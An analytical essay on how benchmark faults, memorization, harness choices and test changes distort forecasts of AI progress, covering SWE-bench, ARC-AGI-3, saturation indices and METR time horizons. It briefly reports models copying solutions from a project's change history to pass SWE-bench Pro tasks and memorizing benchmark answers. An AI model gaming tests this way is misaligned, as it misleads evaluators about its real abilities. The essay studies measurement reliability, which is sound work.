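An independent evaluator that runs every model itself can publish bad results as well as good ones and keep the test conditions the same. If it tests the released model, the developer also can't substitute a special version. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran the tests, Kearns found incomplete results for only 181 of 4,576 models. The gaps did not appear related to a model's size, release date or overall performance, so they probably did little to distort the trend.

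Testing models under identical conditions can still favour some of them, as the gap between GPT-6's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests. Using one harness for every model makes scores comparable but may underestimate what some models can do, while adapting the harness to each model requires the evaluator to decide how much effort to spend on each. Publishing both kinds of score, as ARC Prize did, at least shows how much the choice of harness affects them.

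Independent evaluators also choose which benchmarks and models to include, and they sometimes change their methods. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that many models' scores shifted when Arena redefined its measure of how reliably agents use the command line. Arena said it would recalculate the old scores, which keeps the change from looking like sudden progress. Otherwise, a forecaster would have to start a new trend line.

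Independent testing doesn't prevent developers from training models for a benchmark or fix faulty questions. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, broken software and wrong answer keys. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Excluding the problem tasks changed the models' ranking and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had already stopped using internally, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

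The agent also made mistakes. It found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately proposed fixing. Only 58% of its findings on those tasks clearly matched a fault on the maintainers' list, although the list was incomplete and some of the other findings were probably real. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be well below 25.7%. But tasks that reject correct solutions still lower the best models' scores and flatten the top of a trend line, whether the developer or an outsider runs the test.

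## Benchmarks that were adopted, saturated and dropped

Top scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, much more slowly than in the year before. Faulty tasks could explain part or nearly all of that slowdown, depending on how many of those tasks a model can still pass.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of faults that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model doesn't see the tests used to check its fix, and some of them require details that nobody could work out from the bug report. In one task, the fix had to issue a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a separate discussion.

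OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. The company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three people rating each one. It removed a task if any of the three had a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of them. It kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the old benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. That is a rise of 0.96 in log-odds, about as much as half a year of progress at the following year's pace. Some of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, since fewer than 10% of the new tasks would take a programmer over an hour, compared with 22% of the old ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

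### A ceiling near 84%

The screening missed many faulty tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3, an older reasoning model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the description left open, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

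Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would be solving about 97% of the remaining tasks. However, GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. Counting those as passable raises the highest possible score to 89.8%.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of ceiling. With a ceiling c, the log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(c − s)). The table applies this formula to GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024, the 74.9% from about August 2025, and the 80.9% from February 2026.

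| Assumed ceiling | Growth per half-year, August 2024 to August 2025 | Growth in the half-year to February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 89.8% | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| 83.6% | 1.29 | 1.25 |

Progress seems to have slowed by about 60% if no allowance is made for faulty tasks, but hardly at all if they limit the maximum score to 83.6%. A forecaster who ignored the faults and assumed the 0.35 rate would continue would have expected a score of 90% about 13 months later, which is above both of the lower ceilings.

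The bottom row is sensitive to small score differences, though, because the top score is so close to a ceiling. A top score of 79.9% instead of 80.9% would cut the 1.25 to 0.92. The starting score also comes from one model with freely available scaffolds and was not necessarily the record. The test may well have caused the flattening, but the data can't rule out some real slowing.

### What the models remembered

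GPT-5.2 seems to have passed some of the near-impossible tasks from memory. One task in Django, a web framework, requires a new parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task in the benchmark, over 15 turns, to see what they could reproduce. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the wording of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced one task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

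OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities", but this claim is stronger than its evidence supports. The company did not publish a count of the tasks each model had memorized or an estimate of how much this raised the scores. Memorized details, such as when Django gained a parameter, are also real knowledge that helps with work in Django, though not with a private company's code. The earlier comparison of fresh tasks from familiar and unfamiliar projects put the advantage of familiarity at 4 points or more, which is substantial but does not account for most of an 80% score.

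Faulty tests lower scores, while memorization raises them by letting a model pass tests it would otherwise fail. Because these errors can offset each other, a forecaster who corrects for only one may end up with a less accurate estimate than one who corrects for neither.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's benchmark of longer tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July, four and a half months after the recommendation.

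An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and studying failed attempts. A researcher then reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed all 286 tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

If models always failed broken tasks, the top score could not exceed 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers'. It reached 80.3% partly because some tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. The agents put such tests at 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put them at 9.4%.

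Adding the lenient tasks back, however, raises the maximum score to only 76.7% by the agents' count or 75.3% by the engineers'. Even if it solved every sound task, a model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks (by the agents' count) or 36 (by the engineers') that the reviewers considered too strict, too vague or misleading.

A model may pass a task judged broken by guessing an unstated detail from the style of the surrounding code, remembering the original fix, or looking it up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied the solution from the project's history of changes. The reviewers may also have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could solve. The score means something very different under each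 explanation, and OpenAI's figures don't separate them.

Some of the faults OpenAI later reported were public the day after it recommended SWE-bench Pro, when a LessWrong forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so neither checked this. In another, the tests were too strict because they preserved an old bug, so a correct solution would fail. The post suggested that leniency was a bigger problem than OpenAI later did. The disagreement matters because lenient tests inflate scores and overly strict ones depress them.

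The February audit, by someone outside OpenAI, had already found similar faults. That makes the timing of the withdrawal, a day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, less suspicious.

### Joining the old series to the new

A forecaster who followed OpenAI's advice in February and switched from SWE-bench Verified would have joined a trend rising by 0.35 in log-odds per half-year to one rising by 1.95, so progress on coding would have seemed to become more than five times as fast. If the highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified was 83.6%, the earlier rate was 1.25 after adjusting for that ceiling, and the new rate is only about one and a half times as fast.

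The two periods overlap by at least three months, so a change in the pace of progress is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro may be closer to one another in difficulty, which would make its slope steeper. It may also have attracted more attention just as developers lost interest in its predecessor. Costa's method for MMLU and MMLU-Pro would help here, but it needs models with scores on both tests, ideally from before scores neared the ceiling on either one.

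Indices have the same problem when they replace one test with another. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, the score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 without a new model release, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. The Decoder reports that Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. Anyone who plotted the index without recalculating the old values would have recorded 11 points of progress on the day of the change. DeepSWE may not be a lasting replacement either, given how far Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell when researchers altered the benchmark's tasks.

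### How much of the rise was attention?

Broken tasks can't explain all of the 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro, from 23.3% to 80.3%. They would explain the most if the early leader passed only sound tasks and the later one passed every broken task. In that case, using the engineers' count of broken tasks, 34.1 points of the later score would come from broken tasks and 46.2 from sound ones, so the score from sound tasks would still have risen by about 23 points. Using the agents' count, it rose by at least 30 points.

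This limits how much the faulty tasks can explain, but not how much developers' attention to the benchmark can explain, because practice at fixing bugs also raises scores on tasks without faults.

SWE-bench Verified allows a very rough estimate of how much of the rise in SWE-bench Pro scores was specific to that benchmark. The estimate assumes that both benchmarks have the same slope and that general capability and older coding practice raised them equally. At the Verified rate of 1.25 per half-year, these shared factors would account for 1.66 of the 2.60 rise in log-odds over eight months, leaving 36% specific to SWE-bench Pro. At the uncorrected rate of 0.35, 82% would be left. Some of the remainder would reflect leniency and copying rather than attention, and some of the excluded rise would reflect attention that both benchmarks shared. The share is close to unknown, since the estimates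 range from about a third to four-fifths and depend on an assumption about slopes that nobody has tested.

SWE-bench Pro also draws tasks from private code. Comparing the same models' scores on the private and public tasks would show whether scores on the public tasks had risen faster, but OpenAI's audit doesn't include scores on the private tasks. Using new tasks and a retrained model, as in the earlier bug-fixing example, would distinguish between the kinds of gain.

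Differences in harness are the easiest part to remove. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, runs SWE-Bench Pro itself. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* plots progress since GPT-4o and checks the setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4.

### ARC-AGI-3, with and without help

ARC-AGI-3 saturated within six months of its launch, but only with the right harness. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run used settings adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

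The standard harness gives a slower and odder curve than the mixed record of best scores. The top score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in early September, a gain of 5.8 in log-odds in a little over five months. It then gained just 0.34 in log-odds over the next two and a half months. The remaining games may be much harder without a good memory. But the standard score could also stall just because developers have little reason to improve it once their model gets full marks with their own settings.

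The score on the standard harness also depends heavily on reasoning effort. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels, and its scores on that harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. It scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little. With OpenAI's settings, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level.

Much of the apparent leap between July and September may have come from the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July under the official conditions, but Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model completed every level in the company's agent software. If that result holds for games the software's builders had never worked with, a July model could already do nearly everything ARC-AGI-3 requires. It may not hold, because the earlier harness that nearly solved one game was no help on another.

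ARC Prize believes that leading models have trained on puzzles like its older ones, but its report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't consider whether OpenAI had trained on similar games. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but adds that it doesn't amount to general intelligence and that the games have fixed rules and a narrow format. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, though practice on many similar games would also make a player efficient.

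OpenAI was paying attention to the benchmark. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) appeared on 29 July, five weeks before GPT-6 Astra's result. It mentions one game in which GPT-5.6 completed all six levels with the changed settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. This is evidence that OpenAI worked on elicitation, but it is not evidence about its training either way.

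### What a prize competition can do

Open competitions are better evidence of what directed effort can achieve, because the entrants work on little else. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of non-interactive puzzles, and that the best scored 24% on the private test. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by then, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at eleven times the cost per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%. The winning score in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest was 72.56%.

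In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026), one of the entrants, describes compressing a freely available model with 176 billion parameters to run on a single graphics card with no internet access. In each ARC-AGI-3 game, agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. One of the chosen entries also used weights trained with extra reinforcement learning. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many small improvements rather than a single trick.

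That score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's on the standard harness, despite a much smaller budget. The comparison isn't fair, because the contest uses different conditions and Frieder built the system for these tests. But the result does show that specialised engineering can substitute for a good deal of general capability on this kind of task. It is hard to say how much, because the open models that entrants build on also improved between the two contests. Running the 2026 system with a 2025 model would separate the effect of the engineering from that of the better models, as would scoring the unmodified 2026 model under the same limits.

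### Saturation across many benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated. Older benchmarks and smaller ones were more likely to be saturated, but those with public questions were not, nor were those that appeared more often in developers' reports. These last two findings seem at first to count against targeting as an explanation for saturation.

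Their measure of saturation depends on the gap between the best model and the fifth best:

index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

On MATH-500, the top model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. That gap is about 0.3 times the standard error of 3.4 points, which gives a saturation index of 0.92. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between the first and fifth models was 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22.

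The result on test size follows partly from how the index is calculated. The standard error shrinks as a test gets longer, so the same scores give a lower index on a longer test. LiveCodeBench, which the study lists with 1,000 questions, has an index of 0.77. With 10,000 questions and the same five scores, its index would be 0.44 and it would no longer count as saturated.

The study found that older benchmarks were more often saturated, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It classed 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old as saturated and 54.5% of those over five years old, a trend that was not statistically significant by itself. The trend became clearer in a regression with the other factors. Older benchmarks have had more years of attention and have also been used to test more capable models, so their age can't show which of the two led to saturation.

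The lack of a link with developers' reports looks more relevant. Adjusted for age, the correlation between a benchmark's saturation and how many of those reports included it was 0.05, well within chance. But a benchmark drawn from the reports had to appear in at least five of them to enter the study, which left out most of the tests that developers ignore. The index also doesn't measure whether scores are inflated. It may rise if every developer works on a benchmark and their models bunch together, or fall if only one does and its model pulls ahead. Developers' attention could therefore have large effects in both directions and still show no correlation.

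The comparison of public and private tests is even weaker, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. It is still sensible for benchmark designers not to rely on secrecy alone, as Akhtar and colleagues advise.

The same study separates saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score about the same but remain well below the ceiling. Its index can't distinguish the two because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79%, which the study interprets as stagnation. In early 2026, a forecaster might have interpreted SWE-bench Verified scores the same way, before the audit put the ceiling only a few points above the top score.

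Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler rule, checking whether any model had reached 80% on a benchmark. They applied it to the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks, and found that at least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Fifteen of the other 25 were released in 2025 and eight in 2024. Judging by the release dates they list, models had reached 80% on 24 of the 34 benchmarks from before 2025 and on three of the 18 from 2025.

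The study also found that a developer tends to use a benchmark less, or abandon it, once its models do well on it. This suggests that saturation explains many missing scores, though tests that developers dropped after poor results would be hard to detect from published scores.

A fixed threshold for calling a benchmark solved ignores faults in the benchmark. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have both passed 80% since the study came out, so both benchmarks would now count as solved. By then, one score was a few points below its probable ceiling, and the other was higher than should have been possible honestly.

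Deveci and Ataman interpret the low scores that models usually get on a new benchmark as a sign that earlier gains were often specific to the old one. They acknowledge that the new test may simply be harder, which seems the more likely reason in most cases because designers set out to write questions that current models fail. By contrast, GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI replaced SWE-bench with a cleaner set in 2024. Researchers would need an outside measure of difficulty, such as how well the same people do on both tests, to treat a fall in scores as evidence that developers had targeted the old benchmark.

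All 52 benchmarks in the sample are ones that developers chose to report. The sample can show how quickly targeted benchmarks saturate, but measuring how much more slowly others do would require a matching set that developers had ignored.

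## Composite indices and task-length trends

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a trend over several years, so forecasters combine many tests into one long series. The two most widely used series are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. The ECI links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them, so harder tests can replace older ones as those saturate. METR's time horizon orders tasks by how long they take people.

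The ECI covers more kinds of task than METR's time horizon, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate as the score. METR measures time horizons in minutes and hours, which anyone can understand, but its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

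### From success rates to a time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes, while their ordinary average is 70. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempted each task. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

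Each AI model then attempts every task six times, up to a limit on time and output. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and b is 0.7. Its log-odds of success fall by 0.7 each time the task length doubles, so it succeeds on about 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore about half an hour.

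Agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work by itself for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest.

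The formula is the ECI's S-curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. A horizon therefore reflects lab attention (A) as well as general capability (C). In the earlier worked example, attention added 0.8 to the log-odds in one year. If b is 0.7, that lengthens the horizon by 1.14 doublings, or a factor of 2.2.

This could have a large effect on the trend. A horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 1.71 times a year. If attention adds another 1.14 doublings in the same year, the total is 2.86, and the doubling time falls to 4.2 months. The doubling time stays at 4.2 months only if attention grows by the same amount every year.

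### The latest figures

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. METR released version 1.1 of the test in early 2026, and a commentary on it, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at ten times a year in its headline, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months.

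The table lists the horizons of six models. Some figures come from the first version of the test and some from version 1.1.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
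| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. But the figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks, and that many of those have estimated human times instead of measured ones. Across that interval, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.9 to 4.7 months.

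When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found fast progress on abilities relevant to AI research, but also that these abilities were getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

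These results show that models are still poor at some kinds of judgment, but not how quickly the models are improving. A model's horizon on such work could be far below its coding horizon and still double just as fast.

METR reports similar exponential trends across the domains it compared but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If one domain's horizon is 64 times shorter than another's, it is six doublings behind and would need two years to reach the other's current level with a four-month doubling time. Similar doubling times are some evidence of general progress, but they would also appear if developers were working on all of these domains at once.

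The ECI gives a rate similar to METR's recent one. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130 points) and GPT-5 (150) came out about 13.5 months apart, so the 20 points between them correspond to four doublings, or one every 3.4 months.

Progress may have sped up again since then. METR estimates that progress on the AECI, a version of the index that Anthropic uses internally, has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution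 to research probably caused most of the increase.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also both trained the models and runs the index that produced the 1.9-fold figure, so a change in what it trained for could have contributed to the figure.

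### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The horizons of leading models were mostly between one and four hours in 2025. METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025. With so few tasks, solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how sensitive the estimate was to the choice of tasks. The model succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks lasting one to two hours, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. But it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, and the fitted curve gave a horizon of 59 minutes. Most of those six tasks were cybersecurity contests. According to the post, Anthropic may have avoided training the model for such contests because of their potential for misuse.

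The topics of the tasks were also public. Most of the tasks longer than a minute came from HCAST, a collection whose paper describes each one. In the range of task lengths that mattered in 2025, they were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. A developer could therefore buy or create similar training tasks without training on METR's own. According to the post, developers already wanted models to be good at this kind of work, so METR was measuring "exactly what the labs are focusing on". The post doesn't claim that they trained on similar tasks to improve their horizons.

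The post also argued that METR's choice of curve made exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that they had tried a crude straight-line fit and it also gave exponential growth. The employee attributed the growth to the task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. The post's author agreed that the curve probably didn't matter much, but still considered the overlap with developers' priorities a serious problem.

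A researcher who helped write METR's original paper disagreed with some of the post but listed the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people misinterpret time horizons. The replies are convincing about the curve, but they don't show how much of the steady rise in raw scores came from general capability and how much from practice at these kinds of tasks.

METR has since changed the tasks. The original test had 170, which Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, breaks down into 97 from HCAST, 66 very short software tasks, and seven AI research tasks of at least eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which is too short for rapidly improving models. For version 1.1, METR added some longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, bringing the total to 228.

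The larger task set in version 1.1 makes the result less dependent on a few tasks, but it covers the same fields as before, so it still overlaps with developers' priorities. Some answers may also be in the models' training data. Witkin points out that about a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used.

### How changing the test changes the trend

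Replacing the tasks seems by itself to have made the trend steeper. Using records up to 12 August 2026, Costa compared the horizons of seven models that METR had measured on both versions of the test. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A seven-month doubling time on the old version would therefore become 5.8 months on the new one (5.0 to 6.9 months across the interval) without any change in the models.

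Seven models are too few for a precise estimate. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 1.13 to 1.28. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size would detect an effect as large as the one observed only 63% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, although they had wide margins of error. Ignoring this error would usually make the slope look too small, so the true effect could be larger.

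The new tasks can explain only part of the apparent acceleration. They shorten the doubling time from seven months to about six, but the recent figures are around four. METR's original report, using the old tasks, also suggested that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, although that estimate used only six data points.

Forecasters can avoid a false bend in the trend line by using version 1.1 for every model instead of mixing results from the two versions. They still have to decide which version estimates the slope better. Version 1.1 has more long tasks, which is a reason to prefer it for recent models, but it isn't a neutral standard for judging the old version.

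Costa also found that forecasters depend heavily on METR. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from version 1.1 of METR's test. The evidence came from 16 sources, but Costa calculates that it is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large ones. The audit covers 62 AI systems that Costa selected, so these shares don't describe all the published evidence. Only seven of the systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a horizon. A mistake in METR's tasks could affect all 52 results, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence that the test is right.

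### Errors in the human times

The time horizon also depends on how long people took to complete the tasks, and METR's measurements of those times are fairly rough. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor would change all the horizons but not the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts.

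Witkin argues that the errors are probably not the same for short and long tasks. The people METR hired were often unfamiliar with the work, and METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than them on a set of tasks from METR's code. If specialists save proportionally more time on long tasks, the true horizon has grown more slowly than METR estimates.

If the measured horizon rises from 10 to 640 minutes in two years, it doubles six times, or once every four months. If specialists would take the same time on the short tasks but only 160 minutes on the long ones, a horizon based on their times doubles four times, or once every six months.

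ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. The small changes in the reanalysis are good evidence that random errors have little effect on the trend, but they don't rule out errors that depend on the length or difficulty of the task.

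### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in the fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and tested how well the curve predicted later results, mainly those in the next six months. It then added another result to the earlier data and repeated the test. This is a better check than seeing which curve best fits the whole history, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still make bad forecasts.

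Across the three measures that accelerated, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and a separate line to other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the study supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its precise rate.

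Reasoning models could have caused a general speed-up. They arrived at about the same time as heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per question. If working through a problem in steps helps with most kinds of task, all three measures should rise faster, and so should measures that nobody has tried to raise. METR found similar trends in other domains, which fits this explanation.

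Alternatively, the speed-up may be real but mostly limited to mathematics and programming. Developers worked hard on both subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures that accelerated also concentrate on them. Much of the acceleration would then reflect gains in these two fields.

WeirdML is a programming test with unusual conditions. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on this setup, which could explain why progress on it didn't speed up. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

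The pace may also change when developers can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A developer can multiply a small budget several times in a year, but a budget that is already much of the total can grow only about as fast as the total. The acceleration that METR reports at Anthropic since October 2025 is some evidence against an early slowdown, though it covers one company and its cause is disputed.

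### Can the measures share a distortion?

The choice of tests could also explain part of the acceleration. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that current models can partly do, because a test on which every model scores 0% or 100% cannot be used to compare them. When reasoning models arrived, designers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the tasks these models do best. An index that adds these tests will therefore favour reasoning models.

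The newer benchmarks in the ECI are also steeper, with average slopes about 1.5 times those of benchmarks from before 2024. The index is designed to correct for this, but the correction assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. If some don't, the index can count part of the extra steepness as faster growth in capability.

Something similar could happen with METR's tasks. The shortest ones involve a single action, while longer ones require many actions in sequence. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten independent steps rises from 35% to 60%. Leading models moved from mostly solving the short tasks to making progress on the longer ones around the time reasoning models appeared.

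The ECI and the time horizon could therefore both have accelerated because they began to rely more on multi-step tasks, in which case their agreement doesn't confirm that general capability sped up. The mathematics index adds little independent evidence because it shares benchmarks with the ECI. WeirdML's straight line doesn't settle the question either, because a forecaster would expect it if developers had concentrated on other tasks, but also if the acceleration in the other measures came from changes in their mix of tests.

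Nguyen and Fithian's analysis is a partial check on this explanation. They used AI results to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for a model, then compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, but above that range it rose steadily with each doubling of human time. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

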